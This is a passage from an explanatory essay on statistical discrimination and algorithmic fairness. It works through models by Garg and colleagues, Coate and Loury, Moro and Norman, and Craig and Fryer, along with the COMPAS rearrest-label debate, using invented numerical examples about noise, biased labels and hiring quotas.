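More evidence should reduce the problem of noise, but requiring it can exclude people who cannot provide it. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) extends Phelps's model to a school that sees several features of each applicant, such as grades, references and a test score. The school weights each feature by its precision, which is 1 divided by the noise variance. If the school knows that a feature understates one group's ability by a certain amount, it can add that amount back, but it cannot correct for noise this way.

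An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Two groups of equal size have the same skill distribution as before, and the school has places for a tenth of all students. Grades have a noise variance of 50 for A and 200 for B, perhaps because the school knows A's high schools better. The test has a noise variance of 50 for everyone. If all students can take the test, B gets 47% of the places, and the average skill of those admitted is 65.3. If the school drops the test and has only grades to rely on, B's share falls to 31% and the average skill to 62.5.

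Suppose that everyone in A can take the test but only half of B can. Requiring the test then leaves B with about 31% of the places, the same as dropping it. If fewer than half of B can take it, dropping the test increases B's share. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and that if access is poor enough, dropping the test can also raise the average skill of the students admitted from each group. In their simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved both quality and fairness in some realistic cases and worsened both in others.

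### Noise, biased labels and true differences

Unequal noise is easily confused with biased labels (records that misstate what people in one group did) and with true differences between groups in average skill or risk.

To compare them, suppose an employer accepts people whose expected skill is at least 60. Group A's scores have a noise variance of 25, as before. The employer accepts 13% of A, and would accept 16% if the scores had no noise. The table gives three versions of B. In the first, B's scores have a noise variance of 100. In the second, B is as skilled as A and its scores are equally precise, but its scores and recorded job performance are both 5 points too low, as might happen if the same biased supervisors produced them. In the third, B really is 5 points less skilled on average.

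| Version of B | Accepted now | Accepted without noise | Truly above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier scores | 8% | 16% | 16% |
| Biased labels | 5% | 7% | 16% |
| Lower average skill | 5% | 7% | 7% |

Better measurement solves the first problem but does little for the second, because the classifier learns to predict the biased record more accurately. If only the test scores were too low and the performance records were right, training would correct the error, as the school in Garg and colleagues' model does. But the employer's data are identical in the second and third versions, and the predictions match the record equally well in both groups. The employer can distinguish the two versions only with outside evidence about how the record was produced.

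A gap in average scores therefore does not identify the fault. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports that white Americans' average credit score is 97 points higher than Black Americans' at age 30 and 92 points higher at age 60. Unequal noise alone would not normally produce a gap in averages, so this one probably involves real differences in recorded repayment. Those differences may come from poverty or past discrimination, and the figures do not show how accurate the records are.

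Health care provides a clearer case of a biased label. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, describes an algorithm that used patients' medical costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Costs also depend on income and insurance, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

### Rearrest as a label in COMPAS

Criminal justice has the same problem, because courts have records of who was rearrested but not of everyone who reoffended. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) examines COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published data on COMPAS scores and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be misclassified as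 higher risk. Critics replied that error rates will differ if the groups' true rates of reoffending differ, and that equalising the error rates would sacrifice some public safety.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used three statistical methods to compare Black defendants with others who had similar criminal histories and circumstances. They estimate that being Black raises the risk score by 12 to 19%. They argue that common prediction models amplify the bias in the data, and that the supposed loss of accuracy from making predictions fairer is misleading because accuracy is measured against rearrest.

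For example, suppose 30 people in 100 reoffend in each of two groups, but police rearrest 24 of them in group B and only 16 in group A. A classifier that predicts rearrest perfectly flags 24 people in B and 16 in A. If a parity rule makes it flag 20 in each, it makes 8 errors in 200 when judged by rearrests, so its measured accuracy falls from 100% to 96%. Whether it also gets worse at identifying reoffenders depends on who the four extra people from A are. If they are offenders whom the police missed, the classifier flags as many offenders as before. If it picks them at random from the rest of A, only about one in six is an offender, so it flags fewer offenders than before.

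So a biased label can make a fairness rule seem to reduce accuracy when it doesn't, but a rule may still reduce accuracy even when the label is biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that reliable figures on who commits crimes do not exist. This weakens the critics' appeal to different rates of reoffending, but it also makes it hard to prove that a fairness rule improves the prediction of crime. Their estimate of the effect of race could understate the bias for a similar reason. If police arrest Black people more readily, defendants of different races with the same number of past arrests may not have the same past conduct.

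Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that a simple model predicted outcomes correctly for 89% of non-Black people and 81% of Black people. This gap is consistent with Phelps's noisier signal, but accuracy also depends on how common the outcome is. A program that predicts "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time in a group where 10% are rearrested, but only 60% of the time in a group where 40% are. Blattner and Nelson used AUC, which does not depend on how common the outcome is.

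### Whether accurate use of group information is unfair

Kasy objects that, under most definitions of fairness, a classifier with sound labels is fair if it uses group membership only because this improves predictions. These definitions treat bias as a departure from profit maximisation, so they allow unequal treatment whenever it reflects unequal contributions to profit. In his example, a company's algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that they will have more duties at home, and an economist testifies that this is not discrimination. Kasy would judge the algorithm by its effect on people's welfare, normally giving more weight to those who are worse off.

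This seems to clash with the well-known conflicts between fairness conditions, and between fairness and profit. Kasy answers that the conflicts disappear when profits are maximised, by which he means close to the profits of an employer who could see each person's productivity. An employer with such profits makes almost no errors in either group, so its error rates are almost equal. In the first section's hiring example, where 70 people in A and 30 in B were qualified, it would still give A 40 more jobs than B.

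Kasy proves the point with a bound. If qualified and unqualified hires matter equally to profit, as in that example, the gap between the groups' true positive rates is at most

error rate × (1 / share of all applicants who are qualified and in A + 1 / share who are qualified and in B)

The two shares are 0.35 and 0.15, so the bracket comes to about 9.5. The bound therefore guarantees a gap below 10 percentage points only if the employer misjudges no more than about 1 applicant in 100. The profit-maximising employer in the example misjudged 21 in 100, and at that level the bound guarantees nothing. The true positive rates were 80% and 60%. Kasy's result therefore describes a case with almost no noise. An employer that makes the best possible use of noisy evidence, as Phelps's does, still faces the conflicts.

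His other claim, that inequality can survive perfect prediction, does not depend on the bound. People who judge algorithms by predictive accuracy will also find it harder to answer. In the CCC report's summary of their position, which cites Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, an institution should estimate each person's risk as well as it can and apply one threshold to everyone, so that all people are held to the same standard. On this view, rules that equalise error rates across groups can have odd statistical properties and sometimes harm the groups they are meant to protect. The report also warns that accuracy is less objective than it seems, because two algorithms with identical error rates can make their mistakes about very different people.

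The single threshold works least well where noise is unequal. A borrower with a thin file must meet the same threshold for estimated risk as everyone else, but has less chance of showing that she does. Supporters of accuracy and critics of inequality can agree on better data as the remedy in that case, and Blattner and Nelson's figures for minority applicants suggest that it would reduce both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Where groups truly differ in average risk, better data would confirm the gap, and the two sides disagree about whether a lender or an employer should have to do anything about it.

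## Coate and Loury's model of stereotypes that confirm themselves

Unlike Phelps's model, the one in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes* does not require the groups to differ. They have the same training costs and take the same test. Coate and Loury took the idea of a self-fulfilling stereotype from Arrow but moved the discrimination from wages to jobs. Because paying people different wages for the same work openly breaks equal-pay law and is fairly easy to detect, they assumed that each job pays everyone the same and that discrimination affects only a group's chances of getting the better job.

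### What workers and employers do, in order

Every worker can do the routine job, but only qualified workers can do the skilled job well. All workers want the skilled job because it brings an extra reward.

Each worker has a personal cost of becoming qualified. Costs vary from worker to worker, with the same distribution in both groups. The worker knows this cost and decides whether to invest in becoming qualified. Coate and Loury had in mind investments such as working hard at school or learning good work habits, which an employer cannot check directly. The worker then meets an employer at random. The employer sees the worker's group and a signal, such as a test result or an interview impression, and decides whether to give the worker the skilled job.

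Workers invest before they meet an employer, so they respond to the treatment they expect.

### The employer's threshold and the worker's incentive

The employer's decision comes last but is the easiest to work out first. A qualified worker in the skilled job brings the employer a gain, and an unqualified one causes a loss. The employer does best to accept a worker when

π × q × gain ≥ (1 − π) × u × loss

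Here π is the employer's belief about the group's qualification rate, and q and u are again the shares of qualified and unqualified people who get the worker's score. Dividing through gives

q / u ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (loss / gain)

The left side measures how strong the score is as evidence that someone is qualified. The right side is the strength of evidence the employer requires, which rises as π falls. Coate and Loury assume that q/u increases with the score, so the employer accepts everyone at or above a threshold θ(π) and sets a lower threshold for a group it thinks is better qualified.

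For the worker, training pays only to the extent that it improves the chance of getting the skilled job. A qualified worker gets it with a probability equal to the true positive rate. An unqualified worker still has some chance, equal to the false positive rate. The incentive to invest is therefore

I(θ) = reward × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The two rates therefore help determine how many people become qualified.

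Training is pointless if employers accept everyone or nobody, because the true and false positive rates are then equal. As the threshold rises between these extremes, the incentive to train rises to a single peak and then falls. Raising a low threshold turns away people with scores that are more common among the unqualified, so the false positive rate falls faster than the true positive rate and the incentive grows. Beyond the score that qualified and unqualified people get equally often, the true positive rate falls faster and the incentive shrinks. Lowering the threshold can therefore encourage or discourage training, which matters when a quota makes employers lower it.

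A worker invests if the cost is no more than the incentive. If G(c) is the share of people whose cost is at most c, an equilibrium must satisfy

π = G(I(θ(π)))

Employers' belief π about the share of a group that invests determines their threshold, which determines the group's incentive to invest and therefore the share that does. The belief is correct if that share equals π. If the equation has only one solution, the same share of both groups must invest, but if it has several, employers can hold different correct beliefs about groups A and B.

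### Three scores and two outcomes

Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test whose result is pass, unclear or fail. Suppose that 40% of qualified workers pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear result and 80% fail. The reward for getting the skilled job is 1, and workers' costs of investing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an incentive of 0.8 makes 80% of a group invest. A qualified worker in the skilled job earns the employer 1, and an unqualified one loses the employer 3.

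| Employers accept | True positive rate | False positive rate | Incentive to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Pass and unclear | 100% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Pass only | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Employers always accept workers who pass, because only qualified workers pass, and always reject workers who fail. They only have to decide about workers with unclear scores. With these payoffs, employers accept a worker only if the worker has at least a 75% chance of being qualified. Qualified workers get unclear scores three times as often as unqualified ones, so a worker with an unclear score meets that requirement only if π is at least 0.5.

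If employers believe that 80% of group A is qualified, they accept workers with unclear scores, the incentive is 0.8, and 80% of A invests. If they believe that 40% of group B is qualified, they accept only workers who pass, the incentive is 0.4, and 40% of B invests. The table shows the results for 100 workers from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 80 | 40 |
| Pass | 32 | 16 |
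| Unclear, qualified | 48 | 24 |
| Unclear, unqualified | 4 | 12 |
| Fail | 16 | 48 |
| Chance that an unclear score is from a qualified worker | 92% | 67% |
| Accepted | 84 | 16 |
| Employers' profit | 68 | 16 |

A twofold gap in qualification becomes a fivefold gap in skilled jobs. Of the 40 people in B who invested in becoming qualified, 24 don't get the job they trained for, although two-thirds of the people with their score are qualified.

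Nobody gains from B's position. A worker whose training cost is 0.3 nets an average of 0.7 in A and 0.1 in B. Even a worker whose cost is 0.9, who would not train in either group, has a 20% chance of the skilled job in A and none in B. Employers also earn less from B. Coate and Loury prove that whenever several beliefs about a group can confirm themselves, workers and employers both do better under a more favourable one.

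### Why the stereotype lasts

An employer that kept perfect records would find its beliefs confirmed. About 40% of B's workers are qualified, and those with unclear scores have a 67% chance of being qualified. If the employer hired a batch of B applicants with unclear scores as a test, it would get 24 qualified workers and 12 unqualified ones for every 100 B applicants and lose 12 overall. Its records would be just as accurate for A, but the employer could not learn from them how many people in B would have trained if they had expected to be treated like A.

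Workers in B cannot escape the stereotype individually. A worker whose training cost is 0.5 would gain only a 40% chance of the reward by training, and so stays unqualified. The same person in A would train. If another 10 in every 100 people in B trained, employers would begin to accept unclear scores from the group, but training would cost each of those people more than it was worth to them at the time. Fang and Moro call this an informational externality, because a person who trains also improves employers' view of everyone else in the group and gets no reward for that improvement.

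Employers are stuck for a similar reason. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's change of policy hardly affects what training is worth, and no employer gains by being the first to accept unclear scores from B. If more than a quarter of employers accepted them, training would be worth more than 0.5, over half of the group would invest, and the other employers would profit by following. Coate and Loury allow that an employer promoting its own staff is in a better position, since those workers know whose standards they face. If such an employer understood the model, it could try out different standards to check its beliefs.

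The groups have identical costs, so people who attribute B's lower qualification rate to some inherent limitation are mistaken. But the stereotype would persist even if every employer understood exactly how it worked.

As in Arrow's model, A and B could swap places, so the equations don't explain which group falls behind, but they can explain how an old disadvantage outlasts its cause. Suppose a law once barred B from skilled jobs, so nobody in B invested in training. After the repeal, employers accept the few who pass, the incentive rises to 0.4, and 40% of B invests. Employers would accept unclear scores only if 50% invested, so the share stays at 40% even though the law is gone and no prejudice remains.

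By the same reasoning, the equilibria at 40% and 80% are stable if employers form their beliefs from the previous generation of workers. Any starting belief below 50% leads to 40%, and any above 50% leads to 80%. A third equilibrium, at exactly 50%, in which employers accept a quarter of the unclear scores, is unstable because even the smallest misjudgement moves the group to one of the other two.

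### When only one outcome is possible

With the other numbers unchanged, two lasting outcomes are possible only when the highest training cost is more than 0.8 and no more than 1.6. If the highest cost is 0.7 instead of 1, 57% of B invests even when employers accept only passes. Employers would then find more qualified workers than they expected and start to accept unclear scores. If the highest cost is 2, only 40% of A invests even when employers accept unclear scores, so the favourable belief about A cannot last.

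A better test can also remove the bad outcome. Suppose 70% of qualified workers pass instead of 40%. If employers accepted only workers who passed, 70% of B would invest. A B worker with an unclear score would then have a 78% chance of being qualified, above the 75% that employers require, so employers would accept these workers too.

Coate and Loury also prove a more general result for signals and costs that vary smoothly, when no score is conclusive. If the reward is large enough, or the employer's gain is large enough relative to its loss, at least two different rates of investment above zero can confirm themselves. A rate of zero always can, because employers who believe that nobody in a group is qualified accept nobody from it, and so nobody invests. The proof shows that this extreme stereotype is robust to small errors, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the rates above zero.

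### Fixed wages

In the example, employers earn 0.68 per applicant from A and 0.16 per applicant from B. They would therefore want to avoid B's workers and compete for A's by offering them higher pay. Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay and fair-hiring laws prevent this, and they doubt that flexible wages would change their conclusions about beliefs. Fang and Moro agree that the main results hold when wages are flexible, provided that a worker's output does not depend on how many others do each job.

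Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, note that models like this no longer produce self-confirming stereotypes if each worker can be paid according to their own contribution to output. For example, an employer could offer the skilled job to anyone willing to cover the loss of 3 if they turned out to be unqualified. Qualified workers would accept and unqualified ones would refuse. Training would then guarantee the full reward of 1, so everyone in both groups would invest. This contract works only if employers can later tell who did the job well and workers can afford the penalty. Self-confirming stereotypes are therefore most plausible where people work in teams and the employer sees only the team's output.

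### Investment that employers can see

If employers could see who had trained, they would not need the test or the worker's group, and training would be worth 1 to everyone. Lang and Lehmann (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, explain that earlier models had been discredited because they made the investment visible. In the models of Arrow and, separately, Michael Spence, workers invested in something employers could see, such as education. A low opinion of Black workers could then last only if none of them invested, and plainly many did. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see the investment only through a noisy test, so their low opinion of a group can last even when 40% of its members invest.

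The repair narrows what the model can explain. The model now suits effort and habits much better than degrees and certificates. People whose ability is hard for employers to judge may even have a stronger incentive to earn these qualifications, because employers can see them. Lang and Lehmann report that Black Americans get more schooling than white Americans with the same score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of cognitive skills.

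The model is also hard to test because researchers, like employers, will struggle to observe the investment that matters. Lang and Lehmann concluded that theories of this type had "little empirical content" at the time. That seems fair, since a model that permits several outcomes without predicting which group will get which rules out few patterns in the data.

### When one group's training lowers the other's pay

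In Coate and Loury's model, the groups might as well live on separate islands, as Fang and Moro put it. If B moved from 40% to 80%, nothing would change for A. Moro and Norman consider this a weakness, because it is hard to explain why white Americans supported laws that kept Black Americans out of well-paid work, or why white South Africans supported similar laws under apartheid, if such exclusion brought them no benefit.

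In Moro and Norman's model, firms compete for workers and need both skilled and routine labour for production. The more a firm has of one kind, the less an extra unit of it is worth and the more valuable the other kind becomes. When more people in group A train, skilled labour becomes relatively plentiful, so skilled work pays less and routine work pays more. Both changes reduce group B's incentive to train. They reduce A's incentive too, but as more of A trains, a good score from an A worker becomes stronger evidence of training, and this can outweigh the fall in the value of skilled labour.

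In their main numerical example, the groups are equally large. The test score is either high or low, and qualified workers score high two-thirds of the time and unqualified workers one-third of the time. Output is the square root of the product of the number of qualified workers in skilled jobs and the number of workers in routine jobs. Training costs are spread evenly from −0.02 to 0.18, so a tenth of people would train without any reward.

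| | Both groups, equal outcome | A, unequal outcome | B, unequal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 27% | 55% | 10% |
| Pay for a high score | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.307 |
| Pay for a low score | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Average pay after training costs | 0.320 | 0.416 | 0.309 |

In the unequal outcome, firms give everyone in B routine work, whatever their score. A worker from B with a high score has only an 18% chance of being qualified, and so is worth about 0.15 in a skilled job and 0.307 in a routine one. Training therefore earns B's workers nothing, and only the tenth who would train anyway do so.

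B cannot fix this by training at A's rate, because if 55% of both groups trained, skilled labour would be too plentiful to justify the cost of training. The only equal outcome is the one in which 27% of each group trains. Moving there, A's workers would lose 0.096 each on average and B's would gain 0.011, and average income across the two groups would fall from about 0.36 to 0.32. Discrimination is pure waste in Coate and Loury's model, but in this example it raises average income, because firms put fewer people in the wrong job when one group does most of the training. Moro and Norman also find a case, with higher training costs, in which both groups prefer the unequal outcome because in the equal one nobody trains and firms produce nothing.

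Their model also suggests that a dominant group needs the law to keep skilled work to itself when the group is small. If firms exclude B, a smaller A makes skilled labour scarcer, which gives firms more reason to take a chance on B's workers. In the example, firms would not keep all of B in routine work unless the law forced them to if A made up less than about 21% of the population. A's members also gain the most per person from excluding B when A is small. Moro and Norman see a parallel in apartheid, under which a minority used legislation to reserve the better jobs for itself.

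Flexible wages alone do not produce this conflict. If skilled and routine work contribute to output independently, the groups again have no effect on each other. If firms could see who had trained, a large increase in skilled labour from A would lower the return to training equally for both groups, so they would still have the same incentive to train.

### When workers doubt employers

*Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) models workers' beliefs about employers as well as employers' beliefs about workers. Firms, like workers, can invest. At a cost that differs from firm to firm, they can create a workplace where members of a particular group can do well, for example by offering flexible hours for women. Workers see a noisy signal of whether a firm has invested, just as firms see a noisy signal of whether a worker has trained. Workers then decide whether to apply, and firms decide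 whom to hire. If the share of firms that invest is held fixed, the model reduces to Coate and Loury's.

Workers' pessimism can also confirm itself. If women expect firms to treat them badly, fewer of them train or apply. Firms then have less reason to adapt their workplaces, and the women's expectation proves correct.

Craig and Fryer give an example with two equally large groups of workers. The tipping point is when a third of the workers in each group and a third of firms invest. If both shares start above a third, they rise until everyone invests, and if both start below, they fall to zero. Employers' treatment of unclear scores plays no part in this, because in this example qualified workers are 50 percentage points more likely than unqualified ones to get an offer whether or not firms accept unclear scores. If the share of firms that invest were fixed, only one rate of training would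 be possible, so the two stable outcomes come entirely from the way workers and firms respond to each other.

Craig and Fryer imagine that after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned job discrimination in the United States, employers began to think equally well of Black and white workers. In Coate and Loury's model, the gap between the two groups would soon close. But in Craig and Fryer's model, if Black workers still expected hostile workplaces, they would not invest, and employers would lower their opinion of them again.

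The two-sided model also partly explains which group loses. In it, adapting a workplace costs a firm the same however many people benefit, so firms have less reason to do it for a small group. With the other numbers in Craig and Fryer's example unchanged, a group that makes up less than about 24% of the workforce can only end up at zero investment, while the larger group can still reach full investment. The small group's disadvantage would probably be weaker if the cost rose with the number of people hired.

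Craig and Fryer argue that policies aimed at only one side of the market are therefore unreliable. They propose investment insurance, in which the government sees roughly the same signals as workers and firms and promises to reward those it judges to have invested. The three-score example can illustrate a one-sided version. If the government promises the skilled worker's reward to anyone in B who gets an unclear score and is turned down, training is worth 0.8 to B's workers, and 80% of them invest. Once employers notice, they accept workers from B with unclear scores, and the government no longer has to pay anyone. The scheme is difficult to carry out because the government must see much the same evidence as the employer, including whatever the employer learned in the interview.

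## Hiring quotas in Coate and Loury's model and parity constraints on algorithms

A hiring quota is a more familiar remedy than insurance. *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes* examines whether a quota would change employers' low opinion of a group, and whether the government could later withdraw the quota without the stereotype coming back.

Coate and Loury's quota requires every employer to give the skilled job to the same share of applicants from each group. This is the same constraint as demographic parity, and it does not restrict how an employer reaches the common rate.

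A law requiring the same standard for everyone would be simpler, and it would work in the three-score example. Suppose A makes up 90% of applicants. About 90% of all applicants with unclear scores are then qualified, so employers who had to ignore group membership would accept them all. Training would then be worth 0.8 to B's workers, and 80% of them would train. Coate and Loury ruled this law out because a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw in each case. Their example is an outsider judging whether a university applied one standard in two tenure decisions, which is much harder than counting acceptances. This objection is weaker for a classifier whose scores an auditor can inspect, so rules about thresholds or error rates, such as equal opportunity, are more practical there.

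### When equal acceptance rates imply equal standards

A quota ends the stereotype if employers can equalise acceptance rates only by applying the same standard to both groups. Both groups then have the same incentive to train, so they become equally qualified. Employers then have no reason to treat them differently, and the government can drop the quota.

Whether this holds depends on how a group's acceptance rate changes when employers lower their standard and workers respond. A lower standard directly raises the acceptance rate, but it can also discourage training, which leaves fewer people with good scores. Coate and Loury's sufficient condition is that the direct effect is always larger, so lowering the standard always raises the acceptance rate. Each acceptance rate then corresponds to only one standard.

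The three-score example, in which workers pass, fail or get an unclear score, violates this condition.

| Employers accept | Share that trains | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only | 40% | 16% |
| Pass and unclear | 80% | 84% |
| Also a quarter of those who fail | 60% | 76% |
| Also half of those who fail | 40% | 76% |
| Also three-quarters of those who fail | 20% | 84% |
| Everyone | 0% | 100% |

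Two different hiring standards can lead to an acceptance rate of 84%. Under one, 80% of the group trains and employers reject everyone who fails the test. Under the other, only 20% trains, and employers reach the same rate by accepting most of those who fail.

As a rough rule, Coate and Loury consider a quota safe if the test is a weak indicator of who has trained, or if the average worker would see training as a poor investment even at the highest incentive. With evenly spread training costs, it is enough that the lowest score is less than twice as common among unqualified workers as among qualified ones, or that the highest possible incentive is below the average cost. Neither condition holds in the example, where only unqualified workers fail and the highest incentive is 0.8 against an average cost of 0.5. The rule is awkward for policy because an accurate test and a worthwhile qualification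 are normally desirable.

### The cheapest way to meet the quota

Suppose there are 900 applicants from A, of whom 80% are qualified, and 100 from B, of whom 40% are. As before, the employer gains 1 from a qualified worker in the skilled job and loses 3 from an unqualified one. Without a quota, employers accept 84% of A and 16% of B.

To narrow this gap by one percentage point, an employer can accept one more applicant from B or reject nine more from A. The employer loses a third of a unit on average by accepting an applicant from B with an unclear score, so it accepts all 36 of these first, which raises B's acceptance rate to 52%. After that, it can accept an applicant from B who failed and lose 3 units, or reject nine applicants from A with unclear scores, each worth about 0.69, and lose about 6.2. The employer therefore accepts 32 of the 48 applicants from B who failed and treats A as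 before.

In this example, the quota backfires only if the minority is fairly small. If A made up less than about 81% of applicants, employers would lose less by rejecting some of A's applicants with unclear scores than by accepting applicants from B who failed. They would then accept B's applicants with unclear scores but none who failed, so training would be worth the full 0.8 to B's workers. A's incentive to train would dip for a while, but both groups would settle at 80%.

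### How the minority's training falls

With A at 90% of applicants, a worker from B who doesn't train now has a good chance of getting the skilled job anyway. If π is B's qualification rate, employers must accept a share (0.8 − π) / (1 − π) of those who fail. Training raises a worker's chance of the job by 0.8 times the share of failures that employers still reject, so the next generation's qualification rate is

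0.8 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − π) = 0.16 / (1 − π)

| Generation under the quota | B qualified | Accepted among B's failures | Next generation qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| Second | 27% | 73% | 22% |
| Third | 22% | 74% | 20% |
| Eventually | 20% | 75% | 20% |

Coate and Loury call the end point a patronizing equilibrium. Employers correctly believe that B is less qualified. They meet the quota by accepting people from B whom they expect to be unqualified, which keeps the belief correct. Employers accept 84 of every 100 applicants from each group, but 80 of those accepted from A are qualified, compared with only 20 of those accepted from B. The share of B that is qualified is half what it was before the quota.

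The two groups have equal acceptance rates and equal true positive rates of 100%, but the false positive rate is 20% in A and 80% in B. A regulator who looked only at acceptance rates would miss this difference. Hardt and colleagues warned of this careless selection in one group, and in Coate and Loury's model it can also reduce the number of qualified people.

The formula also gives a rate of 80% for B if B starts at exactly 80%, so equality is possible under the quota, but it is unstable. If employers believed that 79% of B was qualified, they would accept a few failures, and the next generations would be 76%, 67% and 49% qualified, on the way down to 20%. Near 80%, B's distance from 80% roughly quadruples each generation, while near 20%, its distance from 20% shrinks to about a quarter.

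If the government withdrew the quota at this point, employers would accept only those who passed, and B's acceptance rate would drop from 84% to 8%. It would recover to 16% once training returned to its pre-quota level of 40%, so the gains would last only while the quota was in force.

B's workers are nonetheless much better off under the quota. After training costs, the average worker in B gets 0.08 without the quota and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.52 in A, because most of B gets the reward without paying for training. Employers earned 16 from every 100 applicants from B before the quota and lose 172 under it. The objections to patronizing in this model are that it wastes a great deal and maintains a false impression of B's abilities. B's workers might still reasonably prefer it to the original stereotype.

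### How general the failure is

Coate and Loury prove that patronizing equilibria can also occur when scores and costs vary smoothly, not just when there are three scores, if three conditions hold. Over some range of standards, an easier standard must lower a group's acceptance rate by discouraging training. The majority must be large enough, and the payoffs must fall in a suitable range.

But the opposite can happen if, for example, training costs run from 0 to 2 and an unqualified worker costs the employer only 1. Without a quota, 40% of A and 20% of B can train in equilibrium. Under the quota, employers accept a quarter of the B workers who fail the test, yet B's qualification rate rises to 30%, then 34%, and eventually 40%. B's workers still have more reason to train than before, because the old standard for them was so strict. Employers would voluntarily accept unclear scores from B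 once 25% of the group was qualified, so the government could lift the quota after one generation.

A lower target can also succeed where full parity fails. If the law in the original example required employers to accept only 52% of B at first, they would accept every B worker with an unclear score and none who failed. Then 80% of the next generation would train, and employers would accept 84% of B voluntarily. In *Antidiscrimination Enforcement and the Problem of Patronization*, Coate and Loury (1993) studied a similar market in which employers are also prejudiced. According to Fang and Moro, Coate and Loury found that gradually rising targets may remove disparities more reliably than requiring proportional representation immediately. The regulator would still have to know roughly where to set the first target.

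A quota can do harm even without a stereotype. If B's training costs are higher because its schools are worse, employers may view both groups realistically and set fairly easy standards for each. A modest quota then makes them relax B's standard and tighten A's. This narrows the gap in jobs but widens the gap in qualification, because when standards are already fairly easy, relaxing them discourages training and tightening them encourages it.

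Coate and Loury generally preferred subsidies for workers. In the example, a bonus of 0.3 for every worker from B who gets the skilled job would raise the value of training from 0.4 to 0.52. More than half of B would then train, employers would start to accept unclear scores, and the government could phase the bonus out. A subsidy to employers of between a third and 3 for each worker they accept from B would also work here. Above 3, employers would accept everyone from B, so nobody in B would train. But if employers accept nobody from a group, a bonus for getting the job is worth nothing, and Coate and Loury thought a quota might then be the only way to make progress.

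Theory allows both outcomes, so in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested in the laboratory which one people reach. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) did the same for subsidies to firms.

### Quotas when firms compete on pay

Workers in group B gain from the quota in Coate and Loury's model partly because pay is fixed. Moro and Norman (2003), in *Affirmative action in a competitive economy*, let firms set wages and found that the quota can still leave the groups unequal and can also lower the pay of the workers it is meant to help.

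In Fang and Moro's account of how wages adjust, firms pay each worker in the skilled job that worker's expected output. In the routine job, they pay everyone in a group the same as the group's marginal worker, who is just at the threshold between the two jobs. The quota lowers the threshold for B, so firms now expect B's marginal worker to produce little in the skilled job. It raises the threshold for A, so they expect A's marginal worker to produce more than before.

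The hiring example from the first section shows how large the effect can be. The groups are the same size, 70% of A and 30% of B are qualified, and firms comply most cheaply by giving 45% of each group the skilled job. Suppose a qualified worker produces 100 in the skilled job, an unqualified worker produces nothing in it, and any worker produces 50 in the routine job. Assume for now that nobody changes their training.

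| Pay by score | A, no quota | A, quota | B, no quota | B, quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 93 | 93 | 72 | 72 |
| Middle | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Low | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 73.5 | 80.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 |

B's middle scorers move up to the skilled job, but their pay falls because only 30% of them can do it. B's low scorers stay in the routine job, and their pay falls by the same amount. The more of them a firm employs, the more people from B it needs in the skilled job to comply, so firms bid less for them. Employing routine workers from A makes compliance easier, so firms bid more for them.

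The loss may not last, because the quota also changes the incentive to train. In this example, it raises the value of training from 11 to 21 for B's workers, because those with low scores are now paid so little, and lowers it from about 22 to 12 for A's workers. If enough of B's workers respond by training, the group's pay may recover. Fang and Moro conclude that the full effect is indeterminate, since it depends on that response and on which equilibrium the market reaches.

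The pay cut also requires firms to pay A and B differently for the same routine work, which Coate and Loury had assumed the law would prevent. Fang and Moro note that a quota combined with equal average pay for the groups within each job would lead to equal outcomes in this model, though they doubt that governments could easily enforce both in a more complex economy.

They also describe a model by Hanming Fang and Peter Norman, inspired by Malaysia. After 1970, the government there in effect reserved relatively well-paid public-sector jobs for Malays, yet their wage gap with the Chinese minority, which had been narrowing, appeared to widen. In the model, public jobs pay skilled and unskilled workers the same, so better access to them weakens the incentive to train. Private firms then expect fewer of the favoured group's members to be skilled, and those members can lose more from this than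 they gain from the public jobs. This net loss occurs only if private firms' test gives the right result less than three-quarters of the time.

### Parity only at the point of entry

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, are much more hopeful about parity. In their model, workers first compete for places in a temporary labour market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. Workers who get in then move to a permanent market, where firms hire on the basis of each worker's record, without a parity requirement.

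The groups have the same range of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well in skilled work, and a better reputation makes training easier for the next generation, for instance through better access to resources. A group with a poor reputation therefore trains less, performs worse and keeps its poor reputation. Ignoring group membership does not break this cycle, because fewer members of the disadvantaged group can reach a common standard.

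Under parity, firms set a lower training requirement for that group and admit the same proportion of each group, choosing the most able members. They raise the requirement as the group's reputation improves and training becomes cheaper. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to the same reputation, after which firms would hire equal shares of both even without the rule.

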